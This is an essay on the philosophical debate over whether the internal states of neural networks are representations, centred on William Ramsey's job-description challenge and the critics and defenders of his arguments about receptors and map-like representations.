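# The job-description challenge and anti-representationalist readings of neural networks

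## What it means for an internal state to serve as a representation

In cognitive science and machine learning, a representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something else and that the system uses as a stand-in for that thing. For example, a pattern of firing in a rat's brain may stand for the rat's position in a maze, and a pattern of numbers inside an image classifier may stand for a curved edge in a photograph. Psychologists have relied on such states in their explanations since behaviourism declined in the 1950s. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks produce their outputs, describe most of their findings in the same terms.

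Anti-representationalism is the view that some or all cognition or network behaviour can be explained without representations. Its defenders accept that brains and networks have complicated internal structure, but doubt that their internal states do anything that merits the word "representation". The best-known form of this doubt is what the philosopher William Ramsey called the job-description challenge in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Meeting the challenge requires explaining what a state does within a physical system that makes it a representation and not merely a link in a chain of causes.

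### How a neural network works

An artificial neural network is a large arithmetical function built out of simple parts, its units. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (a learned connection strength), adds up the products together with a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed rule. The result is a single number, the unit's activation. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ,

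a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b is the constant and f the rule. One common rule keeps positive sums as they are and turns negative sums into zero. With weights of 2 and −1 and b = 0, inputs of 1 and 0.5 give an activation of 1.5, while inputs of 0.2 and 1 give zero. The kink in the rule matters. If f only passed the sum along, any stack of units would reduce to one weighted sum and the extra layers would add nothing.

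Units come in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the output layer holds the answer, such as a score for each kind of object. Between them are the hidden layers. Neither the data nor the correct answers directly set the activations in these layers, but training shapes them indirectly by adjusting the network's weights. The weights start out random. The network processes an example, and the training program measures the error, which is how far the output is from the correct one. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and the program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions, training stops and the weights stay fixed, though the activations still change with each input.

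In a feedforward network, the simplest design, activity runs once from input to output. A recurrent network takes its input in steps and feeds the hidden activations from each step into the next, so its current state depends on both the current input and what came before. Large language models use transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of activations for each token, revising it layer by layer. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into a given token's list, in proportions that the network computes for each text. The final list yields a probability for each possible next token. A list of n activations corresponds to a point in an n-dimensional space, and interpretability researchers often search this activation space for meaningful directions.

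People began to speak of representations in large part because no engineer decides what the hidden units will respond to. The conference paper *Learning Internal Representations* (1995) credited part of the previous decade's huge growth in network research to the promise that networks could find suitable internal representations automatically. Twenty years later, Yann LeCun and his co-authors defined deep learning as representation learning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) takes their definition as typical of the field. On this definition, each layer turns the representation at one level into a slightly more abstract one. In an image classifier, for example, early layers may come to work as edge detectors, and later layers may become sensitive to parts of objects.

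*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the least demanding usage of "representation", on which any non-constant function of some data represents that data. By this standard, every hidden layer represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Baker and colleagues find this usage productive for a good deal of computer science, but distinguish it from two stricter ones. On the first, a state holds relevant information in a format that some later stage could easily read, even if that information has no effect on the network's behaviour. On the second, the system actually uses the state, so that changing it changes what the system goes on to do.

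### Vehicle, content and error

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as ink on paper, a burst of neural firing or a pattern of activation. The content is what the representation is about, or how it represents things as being. The two rarely share properties; the vehicle for "red" need not be red. Experimenters can locate, record and alter a vehicle like any other physical state. They have no instrument that measures content in this way, so two laboratories can agree about every activation in a network and still disagree about what those activations represent.

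Interpretability researchers have often blurred the distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that "feature" sometimes names a part of the model, such as a unit or a direction in activation space, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can ask about content, such as whether a language model represents facts about the world or only facts about how words are distributed. They can ask separately about vehicles, such as whether the model represents these facts with single units or with directions spread over many units.

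A state with content can misrepresent, meaning that it represents things as being a way they are not. This is surprisingly hard to explain if a state's content is determined by what causes it. Suppose that a certain state occurs whenever an animal sees a dog, and that one evening, in bad light, a horse triggers it. We would naturally say that the animal has misrepresented a horse as a dog. But if the state represents whatever causes it, and horses in bad light are among its causes, then it represents "dog, or horse in bad light" and was correct that evening. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren use it to argue that correlation between a network's activations and the world cannot by itself determine what the activations represent.

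Baker and colleagues compare a person with normal sight and a person in prism glasses that flip the image, who at first reaches left for things on the right. The two people's visual states carry exactly the same amount of information about the scene, so a measure of statistical dependence gives no ground for saying that one person has got the world wrong.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a corresponding case in an artificial network. Part of the network has the task of registering whether two shapes are the same. For one pair of inputs, it wrongly enters its "same" state, and the network then outputs the wrong label. The paper treats "misrepresentation" as the natural term for this and suggests that the misrepresentation may even help explain the wrong output. A sceptic can answer that each activation took the value that the inputs and weights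 dictated, so the arithmetic contained no error. The state can be called wrong only by some standard of what that part of the network is for. Much of the later dispute is about whether such a standard belongs to the network or to the people who study it.

### The job-description challenge

Ramsey's worry goes back to the mid-1980s, when he was a graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, then a centre of research on neural networks. He recalls that when he asked how exactly the internal nodes and connections were supposed to function as representations, people often shrugged and asked what else they could be doing. He thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

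Ramsey's argument starts from the premise that representation is a functional notion. Something is a representation because of the job it does, just as a doorstop is a doorstop because of the job it does. Driftwood on an empty beach may happen to form the shape of a map to a nearby lake, but it represents nothing until someone uses it as a map.

In everyday cases, a mind uses the representation, as when a driver reads a road sign. A brain or neural network has no such reader inside it, and positing one only moves the problem, because that reader would need its own internal representations and another reader to use them. So anyone who posits internal representations has to explain what it means for something that is not a whole mind to use one. The explanation has to be in physical or computational terms, like those in the rest of the theory.

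To serve as a representation, an internal state must have content, and that content must bear on what the state does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto that its owner can use only to soak up spilled milk. The map still shows the streets, but that has nothing to do with how it dries the table. Ramsey requires a connection between content and use, though at first he leaves open what kind. On many theories, a state's content depends on its history or its relations to distant things, neither of which can act on anything inside a head.

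Ramsey illustrates the demand with a biologist who explains some organic process by positing a structure and calling it a pump. When asked how it pumps, the biologist says only that it absorbs a certain chemical. A pump moves material from one place to another, so the biologist has described a sponge and labeled it a pump. In the same way, a theorist who says that a state represents because it relays a signal from one event to another has described a relay. Since relays are everywhere, representations in that sense would be everywhere too, a result Ramsey calls pan-representationalism.

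The compass example separates two questions that philosophers had tended to treat as one: what gives a state its content, and what makes it serve as a representation. The needle gets its content from the way its position varies reliably with magnetic north, but it serves as a representation because someone uses it to find direction. A person could understand the magnetism completely without knowing that anybody navigates by a compass. Ramsey admits that the example is imperfect, since a compass has a thinking user and a theory of the mind cannot assume one. Still, it shows why even a good theory of content leaves the challenge unanswered. He also thinks the question about use is more urgent for a working scientist. A scientific theory can show that some process needs a state to stand in for something, and leave philosophers to explain how the state got its content. If it can't show what the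 state does as a stand-in, there is no reason to consider it a representational theory.

Ramsey argues that scientists can't meet the job-description challenge by defining "representation" as they please. In 1982, the psychologist Herbert Roitblat defined a representation as any internal change caused by experience, and concluded that the existence of representations should rarely be in dispute. Ramsey compares this to an imagined "representational theory of diseases", whose inventor announces that representations cause most illnesses but uses the word for viruses and bacteria doing what they ordinarily do. The viruses and bacteria explain a great deal, but the notion of representation has no part in the explanation.

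The disease case also shows what was wrong with Ramsey's earlier approach. In a 1997 article he asked whether the notion of representation helped explain anything in theories based on neural networks, and set aside whether the states really were representations. Ten years later he called that a mistake. A germ helps explain a disease, so helping to explain something can't be the test. The state has to play its explanatory role as a representation, and a state that fails this stricter test generally isn't one. Ramsey adds that people who posit representations expect them to explain certain things, above all error. A technical sense of "representation" that leaves no room for misrepresentation therefore loses what made the term useful.

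An answer to the challenge can fail in two ways. It can leave the job unexplained, as Ramsey thinks the philosopher Ruth Millikan does when she says that an interpreter "consumes" a representation, without enough detail on how anything inside a cognitive system could do that. Or it can explain the job in terms that have nothing representational about them, which is his complaint against Fred Dretske, whose theory builds on states that reliably indicate some condition. Any successful reduction might seem open to the second complaint. Ramsey responds with examples of theories that he thinks meet the challenge.

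Ramsey does not define what makes a state a representation. He thinks that the ordinary concept is a cluster of loosely related features, and that definitions of it let in absurd cases. The computer scientist Allen Newell, for example, proposed that X designates Y for a process when the behaviour of the process, given X, depends on Y. By that definition a cold beer designates the drinker's dinner, because what digestion does with the beer depends on what the drinker has eaten. Ramsey instead looks at what a state does and asks whether that role is recognisably representational, which he concedes is a judgment call. This is the weak point of the challenge, because two people can agree about every cause and effect of a hidden unit and still disagree about whether its role is representational.

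In the job-description challenge, Ramsey asks whether describing a system in representational terms helps explain it, and whether the internal state does the job that the description assigns to it. He does not ask whether we could describe the system this way or whether we must, because both answers are trivial. We can say even of a rock that it believes it ought to sit still, and we can always, in principle, describe a system in terms of physics instead.

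Yetman has tried to meet a demand of this sort for language models. He shares the worry, and quotes a later remark of Ramsey's that the representational theory of mind is turning into a theory of whatever is causally relevant to processing. He then proposes four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent some feature:

- the state carries information about the feature;
- the system can exploit that information;
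- exploiting it enables behaviour towards the feature that survives small changes in circumstances;
- the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

He argues that language models meet all four conditions in at least some cases. The conditions are stricter than the ordinary use of "representation" in machine learning, and an experimenter can test them, which isn't possible with Ramsey's appeal to judgment. A critic who sides with Ramsey could still ask whether a well-placed detector that drives the right behaviour would meet them, and whether a detector represents anything.

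### Ramsey's four notions

Most of Ramsey's book applies the challenge to four things that researchers have meant by "representation".

| Notion | What is supposed to make a state a representation | Ramsey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output | One component of a computation passes it to another as standing for a value, such as a number to be added | Accepted |
| Map-like (his "S-representation") | It serves as part of an internal model whose structure matches its target | Accepted |
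| Receptor | It reliably responds to, or varies with, some condition | Rejected: a causal mediator |
| Tacit | The system as a whole holds the information in how it is built or disposed to behave | Rejected: a disposition |

Ramsey finds the two notions of representation that pass mostly in classical computational theories, which treat the mind as a processor of discrete symbols. He finds the two that fail in neural network models and in neuroscience. He compares these failed notions to the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, the spheres held the stars in formation as they moved around the Earth. Copernicus kept the spheres even though the stars in his system stood still and needed nothing to hold them. Ramsey believes that network theorists have kept representations in much the same way. In a review of the book, the philosopher Mark Sprevak called its conclusion "partial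 eliminativism" because it removes representations from some theories of the mind but not others.

Grush (2008), in a review also titled *Representation Reconsidered*, praised the treatment of each notion but objected to the way they are sorted, because the kind of representation a theory posits is separate from the kind of model it uses. Tacit representation also occurs in classical systems. Some theories borrowed from control engineering hold that the brain runs an emulator, an internal model that predicts the results of a movement before sensory feedback arrives. These theories do not resemble classical symbol processing, yet they posit the map-like representations that Ramsey accepts. The objection does not refute his case against receptors, but it does block the step from "receptors are not representations" to "networks have none". A network might contain an internal model, and the only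 way to find out is to examine that network.

### Three different denials

Critics of representational talk often run together three claims that need different support.

The most modest anti-representationalist claim is that a given state is not a representation. For example, a hidden unit that responds to vertical edges might be only a causal mediator. To defend this claim, a critic has to describe what the unit does and show that this role lacks something representation requires. Ramsey makes this kind of claim about receptors and tacit representation, although his claims cover whole classes of states.

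The claim that no state of any neural network is a representation is much stronger than the claim that a particular state isn't one. Examining states one at a time can't establish it. That would take an argument that applies to every network, for instance that representing requires a living body or a certain kind of history that no artificial network has. Ramsey doesn't make this claim. He regards it as an open empirical question whether various psychological processes, even in brains, use representations, and he objects to what the newer theories posit.

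On a deflationary account, talk of representation is useful but does not describe a special relation between a state and the world. A deflationist can keep the vocabulary and accept every experimental result about what a state responds to and what it causes. An experiment showing that a state drives behaviour is evidence against someone who thought the state had no effect, but not against the deflationist. Deflationism also changes what the other two denials could mean. If there is no further fact for representational talk to describe, then denying that a state is a representation can only mean that describing it as one is unhelpful. Daniel Dennett holds a view of this general kind, on which a system counts as representational only in so far as it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and goals. Ramsey acknowledges that, for Dennett, the search for a state with a distinctively representational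 job is misguided from the start.

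## Conceptual arguments from simple devices: detectors, triggers and maps

Ramsey argues against the receptor notion of representation using examples from simple devices. If part of a gun or a thermostat meets all of a theory's conditions for representing something, but nobody would say that it represents anything, then the theory is incomplete. The argument matters for neural networks because researchers often say that a hidden unit represents whatever activates it most strongly, which treats the unit as a receptor.

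### The argument against receptors

In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A state is a representation only if it does the job of one, so its content has to bear on what it does in the system.
2. On the best version of the receptor notion, a state represents a condition if it indicates that condition and the system recruited it for that reason.
3. A gun's firing pin, the metal strip in a thermostat and a car's spark plug all meet this standard.
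4. Each of these parts only passes on an effect, and we can explain everything it does without mentioning content.
5. So meeting the standard does not make a state a representation.
6. Neuroscientists and network theorists call feature detectors and hidden units representations because they meet this standard, and give no further reason.
7. So these theories give us no grounds for regarding such states as more than causal mediators.

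The standard in premise 2 is Fred Dretske's. He first required certainty, so that a state V indicated a condition T only if P(T | V) = 1. This definition ran into the disjunction problem, because often only "dog, or horse in bad light" is certain. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, gives the weaker definition that replaced it. V indicates T if

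P(T | V) > P(T)

where T is one of the conditions that can accompany V. In other words, T is more likely when V occurs than it is in general. Suppose that a room has smoke in it 1% of the time, and that when a certain sensor trips, there is smoke 60% of the time. The sensor indicates smoke, even though four in ten of its alarms are false.

Indication in this sense is everywhere. The level of the sea, for example, indicates the position of the moon, but the sea does not represent the moon and can't get its position wrong. Dretske therefore also required recruitment, in which learning, natural selection or a designer gives an indicator a role in a system because of what it indicates. The indicator then becomes a representation with the function of indicating T, and it misrepresents if it occurs without T.

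When a gun's firing pin touches the cartridge, it is much more likely than usual that someone has pulled the trigger. Gunsmiths include the pin because its position depends on the trigger's, which lets a person control when the gun fires. Likewise, designers chose the strip in a thermostat because it lengthens as the room warms. A spark plug links the accelerator pedal to the drive shaft, and an engine whose plugs fired regardless of the pedal would be useless. The pin can even go wrong in Dretske's sense. If a knock drives it forward while nobody is touching the trigger, it has moved without the condition it is there to indicate.

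Ramsey concludes that Dretske's conditions pick out causal mediators. Once we know how the firing pin depends on the trigger and the cartridge on the pin, saying that the pin represents the trigger adds nothing. He makes the same point with a tree that he plants where its shadow will cool his yard. He relies on how the shadow depends on the sun, but he uses the shadow for shade. If he used it as a sundial, it would inform him of the time. A system can thus use something that responds reliably to something else, and use it for that reason, without using it as a representation.

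If receptors did count as representations, so would parts of thermostats, smoke detectors and automatic taps, which is the pan-representationalism that Ramsey warned against. Facchin adds that the notion would have nothing distinctively psychological about it and would explain nothing that the causal account leaves out. In a comment on Gualtiero Piccinini's review, *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, Ramsey wrote that readers had taken his book as an attack on representation, when he was trying to defend the notion from a "creeping deflationism" according to which virtually everything contains representations.

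However, Morgan (2013) points out in *Representations gone mental* that someone can accept Ramsey's premises and still resist his conclusion. The tree example shows that being a recruited indicator is not enough to make something a representation, but a particular receptor might still be one because of something else it does. For example, fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and keep the fly out of extreme heat. The fly uses them to stay cool, as in Ramsey's shadow example, but they might also inform the fly about where the heat is. The argument therefore depends on premise 6, a claim about what scientists' theories offer, which has to be checked theory by theory.

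### Two cars on an S-shaped track

Ramsey also has to show that something passes the test that the firing pin fails, and his example is an equally mindless machine. Two toy cars must get through an S-shaped track without a driver. One has a rod that steers the car when it touches the wall. The other has a groove inside it, cut to the shape of the track. As this car rolls forward, a rudder connected to the driveshaft moves along the groove, and each bend in the groove turns the wheels.

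On Ramsey's view, only the groove car uses a representation. The rod responds to the wall, and we can fully explain the steering by saying that the rod touched the wall and the wheels turned. The groove doesn't respond to the track. To explain why it gets the car through, we have to mention that its shape matches the track's and that the car steers by it in place of the track. Neither car has a mind, which helps Ramsey's case because he wants to show that a mechanism can use a stand-in without anyone interpreting it.

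The two cars would also behave differently on a track with different bends. The rod car might well get through, since its steering depends on whatever wall it meets. The groove car would still steer in an S and crash, and it would be natural to say that the groove misrepresented the track.

Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, thinks that Ramsey, in treating the groove as a representation, makes the same mistake he finds in others. A key matches its lock in shape, its owner uses the match to open the door, and the match explains why the door opens, yet the key does not represent the lock. For Tonneau, using X to represent Y requires some knowledge of Y that doesn't come from X. For example, someone who navigates by a map must already know what distances and angles are. The groove car doesn't even have sensors that could give it knowledge of the track. Tonneau also rejects internal representation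 altogether, because an animal whose only access to its surroundings is through internal states could never compare those states with the surroundings.

Tonneau's condition is too strict to help sort one kind of internal state from another, but his example of the key does show that having and using a structural match is not enough for representation. A defender of the groove could answer that a key works by touching its lock, while the groove steers the car around bends that the groove never touches. This answer adds the condition that a representation be separate from its target, which more careful accounts of map-like representation state explicitly.

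### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Facchin takes his target from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski, whose account he considers the most demanding available. On this account, an internal state V is a map-like representation of a target T, for a system S, when it meets four conditions:

- Structural match: parts of V pair off with parts of T, and relations among the parts of V pair off with relations among the parts of T.
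- Use: S exploits this match to guide its actions towards T.
- Decoupling: V can do its work while cut off from T.
- Error detection: S can detect when V is wrong.

Gładziejewski takes the conditions from ordinary maps. Places that are further apart on the ground are further apart on a street map, and a traveller relies on this when choosing the shorter route. People can use the map to plan a visit to a city they have had no contact with, and they judge it inaccurate if they keep getting lost using it. He reasons that an internal state with these features does what a map does, and so serves as a representation.

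V is weakly decoupled from T if no causal chain runs from T both to V and to the part of the system that uses V. It is strongly decoupled if the whole system has no causal contact with T. Ramsey's groove car would fail the last of the four conditions because nothing in it detects when the groove is wrong, so Gładziejewski requires more than Ramsey does.

Facchin argues that receptors can meet all four conditions. Structural match is easy to achieve. The thermostat's strip gets longer as the room gets hotter, so ordering the strip's states from shortest to longest also orders the corresponding temperatures from coldest to hottest. Any receptor whose states track a range of conditions will have some match of this kind.

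The condition about use is harder to meet, and Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) used it to distinguish map-like representations from receptors. According to Facchin, they argue that a receptor does not exploit the match. Suppose the strip has three states, for cold, mild and hot, and someone scrambles the lengths so that the longest state now goes with mild. The thermostat works as well as before, as long as each state still occurs at its own temperature and still sets off the right response. The system was therefore not using the order of the lengths, whereas a traveller does use the layout of a street map and would get lost if it were scrambled.

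Facchin replies that receptors depend on another kind of order, the order of their states in time. If the room goes from cold to mild to hot while the strip goes through its states for cold, hot and then mild, the thermostat will respond wrongly. He adds that the sequence of any receptor's states must match the sequence of conditions in the world. If the two were unrelated, no state of the receptor would make any condition more likely, so the receptor would not indicate anything.

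Much of Facchin's argument depends on this reply, which is open to doubt. Any disturbance to the order in time makes some state occur at the wrong temperature, and that error alone is enough to explain the malfunction. The order therefore seems to contribute nothing beyond what the separate states do. Nicholas Shea describes a similar case, in which monkeys have three alarm calls for three predators, and the higher-pitched calls happen to go with the taller animals. Shea says that the monkeys respond to each call separately and don't use the ordering by pitch. Facchin answers that calls made in the wrong order would get monkeys killed, but a single wrong call would do the same. With a street map, by contrast, the relation between the marks makes its own contribution, because the traveller compares two distances and acts on the comparison.

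Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use decoupling to distinguish representations from receptors. They allow that receptors can guide action, but only as reactions to the surroundings, whereas a representation lets a system start acting towards something absent. Facchin's counterexample is a robot that Inman Harvey and colleagues evolved to follow a moving target with a camera. When the target was out of view, one noisy unit, which fed its own output back into itself, set the robot spinning until it found the target. Facchin classes that unit as a receptor because it was connected to a touch sensor. But it is hard to see what the unit indicates while the robot spins, since nothing in its activity varies with where the target is. The example therefore shows that a receptor can start an action, but not that it can stand in for an absent target.

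A robot that Simon Bovet built comes closer to meeting all the conditions. Each of its senses has a small network that compares the actual input with the input expected from activity in the rest of the system. The difference drives the motors. For instance, when the robot moves forward, the expected visual input is an expanding image, and a mismatch signal spreads if the image doesn't expand. In a T-shaped maze, the robot learned to find a reward by favouring a link between touch and movement over a competing one between vision and movement. Facchin counts the mismatch signal as error detection. He also counts the robot as strongly decoupled from the reward at the start of each trial, when the two are in different arms of the maze.

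### The smoke alarm and the capacitor

Facchin imagines a modified smoke alarm to show that a state could meet Gładziejewski's conditions and still not represent anything. In an ordinary optical alarm on the ceiling, smoke deflects a beam of light onto a sensitive surface, which closes a switch and powers the bell. Suppose fires in the building also give off heavy fumes that stay near the floor after the fire is out. The alarm must keep ringing until ventilation clears the fumes, but it has no contact with them.

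An engineer solves the problem by placing a capacitor, a component that stores charge and releases it slowly, between the switch and the bell. A longer fire leaves more fumes and more charge. When the fire goes out, the bell keeps ringing on the stored charge for about as long as the fumes linger. The same fire produced both the charge and the fumes, so the amount of charge indicates the amount of fumes even though neither acts on the other.

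To detect errors, the engineer adds a timer that silences the bell after a set interval unless a heat-sensitive strip registers a rise in temperature and stops the countdown. If there is no heat, there was probably no fire, and the original sensor tripped by mistake.

Facchin holds that the capacitor now satisfies all four conditions because it matches the fumes over time, the alarm depends on that match, the whole system is cut off from the fumes, and the timer detects the errors. Yet the capacitor only stores the power that keeps a bell ringing. If it is not a representation, the four conditions do not describe a representational job, and map-like representations fail the challenge just as receptors do.

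One could answer that some map-like representations are simply much simpler than anyone had thought. Facchin responds that adding the timer does not change how the capacitor works, and that without the timer the capacitor wouldn't count as a representation even for Gładziejewski. This response fits badly with the premise that representation is a functional notion, because a thing's role can change when the thing itself does not, as when a hiker starts to navigate by a piece of driftwood. Facchin also makes a better response, that the timer leaves the capacitor's role in the system unchanged. But the example has two weaknesses. The timer checks for fire and not for fumes, so it can't detect a capacitor that holds too much or too little charge after a real fire. And the alarm supposedly exploits a match in time, the same kind of match that was doubtful in the case of the thermostat.

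Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's second defence is a test of whether the match is causally relevant. If changing how well V matches T changes how well the system performs, the match helps explain the system's success. Facchin applies the test to the firing pin, which passes because the less its position corresponds to the trigger's, the more often the gun fires at random. His reply works against anyone who thinks passing the test is enough to make something a representation, but not against the weaker claim that a state isn't serving as a map if its match makes no difference to performance.

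Facchin's conclusion depends on the premise that receptors are not representations. Someone who rejects that premise can argue instead that receptors are representations because they do what map-like representations do. Facchin also limits his conclusion to map-like representations and leaves open whether the values that one component of a computation passes to another meet the challenge.

### Whether receptors and maps differ in function

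Morgan had argued for the same equivalence eight years earlier by comparing Dretske's account with that of the psychologist C. R. Gallistel. For Gallistel, an internal state represents something in the world if it meets three conditions. First, there must be a homomorphism between the two, which is a mapping that preserves relations but may map several items to one. Second, causal influence from the thing represented must maintain this mapping. Third, the state must help guide behaviour towards that thing.

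Morgan argues that without the homomorphism, what remains is essentially Dretske's account, on which a state responds to a condition and has been recruited to guide behaviour towards it. The homomorphism adds no real restriction, because anything that varies reliably with something else will preserve some of its relations, which is what makes measurement possible. An oil warning light is still a measuring instrument, even though it has only two states and a fuel gauge has many. Morgan concludes that a richer match allows a state to express more but does not affect whether it represents at all.

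Biological clocks illustrate the equivalence. Most living things have an internal chemical cycle of about 24 hours that times their activity. Daylight keeps this cycle in step with the Earth's rotation. Gallistel and Dretske both count these clocks as representations. A Somalian cavefish that evolved in darkness has a clock with a 47-hour period that daylight does not set. This clock meets neither Gallistel's nor Dretske's definition of a representation. Plants also have clocks, and Ramsey told Morgan in correspondence that these might count as map-like representations.

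Morgan and Facchin both put receptors and maps in the same category. Facchin takes this to show that maps fail the challenge. Morgan allows that both may be representations, but argues that neither is distinctively mental, since plants have them. He thinks we need a richer notion of representation to explain how people remember past events or plan next year's holiday, where the brain has to use a stand-in for something that isn't present.

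Ramsey's groove is a problem for the equivalence. The groove matches the track and steers the car, but it would keep its old shape if someone bent the track, so it does not respond to the track. Morgan can reply that Gallistel requires a causal link that the groove seems to lack, and that the builder may have cut the groove after looking at the track. But a link through the builder is quite unlike the constant influence of daylight on a clock. So Morgan's argument shows that Dretske's account and Gallistel's largely coincide, though Ramsey's two examples still differ, because one steers by a current signal and the other by a fixed model.

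### Success in the world

Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, defends receptors by giving them a larger explanatory role. Ramsey says we need map-like representations to explain how a system that works on an internal model succeeds in the world. Sprevak replies that explanations of this kind are common throughout cognitive science. To explain why someone makes good judgments about edges, a neuroscientist assumes that activity in certain cells of the visual cortex represents edges. If that activity had nothing to do with edges, we could not explain why inferences based on it turned out well.

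Sprevak builds on Ramsey's distinction between a state's content and its role. He proposes that an edge detector may get its content from reliable response, and may be a representation because of its place in the agent's wider model of the world. The firing pin is no objection to this proposal, because it shows only that reliable response is not enough to make something a representation. Sprevak also thinks Ramsey ties map-like representation too closely to structural match. A crude map of the United Kingdom can represent the country without matching its structure. The letters on a car's number plate may also match the structure of a dog's name without representing the name.

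The difficulty is that a correspondence between pin and trigger also explains why a gun succeeds in firing when its owner wants it to. Sprevak avoids this result by speaking of agents that make inferences, which guns do not. But Ramsey had asked for something close to an account of what makes a mechanism draw an inference rather than just pass on an effect. Tonneau complains that Ramsey, too, uses "reasoning" and "inference" without defining them in a way that doesn't already assume representation. The philosopher Frances Egan accepts that content helps explain success but treats it as a gloss on a causal theory. Anyone who wants content to be more than a gloss has to say which features of a system's processing make a correspondence serve as a premise in an inference.

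Robert Rupert tried to supply the missing features in 2018. He proposed that receptors represent when they belong to systems that produce intelligent behaviour through distinctively cognitive processing, which rules out guns. Facchin objects that Rupert does not say which kinds of processing count. Predictive coding, for example, is a leading theory of how the brain works, but it began as a way to compress data, so it is unclear whether it is distinctively cognitive.

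### Receptors in things seen as organisms

*Representation Re-construed* starts from the fact that cognitive scientists do not say that firing pins represent triggers, although they should if they used the receptor notion as Ramsey describes it. The paper suggests that they also apply an unstated condition, that a state represents what reliably causes it only if the state works within a mechanism that produces an organism's behaviour.

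An "organism" here is anything to which people attribute goals, behaviour that serves those goals, and internal mechanisms that produce the behaviour. Frogs fit this definition easily, so their cells that respond to small moving objects represent flies. The cells also respond to airgun pellets, but the frog's goals make flies the content, because flies feed frogs and pellets do not. Guns hardly fit the definition at all. Herbert, a robot that wandered around a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collecting soda cans, is an intermediate case. The paper predicts that people will be as hesitant about whether Herbert has representations as they are about whether it has goals.

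The proposal is a plausible description of how scientists talk. It explains why calling the firing pin a representation seems absurd and calling the edge detector one doesn't, even though both are relays. But the paper describes only when people call a state a representation, and explicitly leaves open what makes it one. Ramsey could accept the description and still say that the practice is mistaken.

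In artificial networks, the proposal would make representation depend partly on people's impressions of a program. People attribute goals to a chatbot far more readily than to a program that sorts photographs. If both programs contained units that responded to the same feature and affected later layers in the same way, the proposal would favour calling the chatbot's unit a representation but not the photo sorter's. This may reasonably describe how people use the word "representation", but a researcher couldn't learn anything about the units from it.

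### Which theories the argument reaches

Morgan's examples support Grush's objection that kinds of representation do not correspond to kinds of model. Grush's emulators are standard in the neuroscience of motor control, where they are called forward models. Other network models track eye position by settling into one of a row of stable states, each corresponding to a different position. In trained classifiers, the distances between patterns of hidden activation can mirror the similarities between categories.

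Ramsey accepts that some network theories contain map-like representations but regards them as exceptions. Morgan replies that such theories are central to current neuroscience, and his case is stronger on this point. But not all of the examples meet Ramsey's original requirement, which was a structural match that the system uses. A forward model explains a skill by how the brain uses a prediction, whereas the distances inside a classifier show only that a match exists. Interventions are needed to test whether language models use the structural matches found in them.

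### A return to behaviourism?

Ramsey suspects that cognitive science is going through a "revolution in reverse". He argues that if the newer theories keep only the word "representation", they explain behaviour by chains of causes, much as behaviourists did. Piccinini set out Ramsey's reasoning in numbered steps, including the premise that connectionism, the approach that explains cognition with neural networks, is right. Ramsey answered that he endorses no particular theory, and claims only that if connectionist models of the kind he discusses are correct, then there are no representational mental states of the sort we ordinarily take ourselves to have.

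In 1930, the behaviourist Clark Hull proposed that sequences of events in the world leave an organism with an "intimate functional copy" of those sequences, a kind of knowledge that can unfold by itself. This copy matches the order of outside events and helps the animal solve problems. Tonneau, who writes as a behaviourist, sees no reason to deny that it is a map-like representation, although Ramsey does deny it. If Tonneau is right, at least one prominent behaviourist had already proposed map-like representations, which behaviourism supposedly lacked.

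Tonneau also distinguishes two traditions within behaviourism. Hull's followers placed intermediate causes inside the organism, between stimulus and response. J. R. Kantor, B. F. Skinner and James Gibson, to varying degrees, explained behaviour by an organism's past dealings with its environment and left the study of the nervous system to another science. A theory built from hidden units and learned connections has something in common with Hull's tradition but little with Skinner's. Tonneau therefore sees the move from map-like representations to neural networks as replacing one theory of inner causes with another.

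The resemblance to behaviourism that Ramsey points out is real, because a theory that posited only receptors would explain behaviour by inner links without needing content. Whether network theories are like that depends on the receptor argument and premise 6, which are both still disputed, and calling the theories behaviourist adds no evidence on either.

### From devices to large networks

The firing pin is a counterexample to Dretske's claim that a state represents something if it indicates that thing and was recruited for its role because it does. Training a network adjusts the weights so that useful activations have more effect on the output, which is recruitment in roughly Dretske's sense. Many hidden units will therefore indicate something and have their role because they do. A firing pin meets the same conditions with respect to its trigger, so showing that a unit responds to curves,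 and that training gave it a use for that reason, is not enough to show that it represents curves.

However, intuitions about devices cannot show that the hidden unit is a mere mediator. We can judge the firing pin confidently because we know how the whole gun works, but we usually know what a unit in a network responds to long before we know what it does. In 1988, Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network to work out the shape of objects from their shading. Some of its units responded much like the cells in visual cortex that neuroscientists call edge and line detectors. Going by those responses alone, we would have misjudged what the units did, because when the researchers examined their role in the network, the units appeared to extract curvature.

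Scale weakens the analogy further. A single bend in Ramsey's groove isn't a map of the track, though the whole groove may be, so deciding whether one unit is a representation doesn't settle whether a thousand units together are one. Many representations also don't automatically add up to a larger one. Facchin remarks that putting a map of Sydney north of a map of Rome does not produce a map that misplaces the two cities. Whether a group of units forms a model depends on whether later parts of the network use the relations among them.

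It is also unclear what causes these intuitions. People may refuse to call a capacitor a representation because of its role in the alarm, or because it is a cheap component with nothing lifelike about it. If the second explanation is right, their readiness to find representations in a fluent chatbot is no more reliable than their refusal to find them in a smoke alarm.

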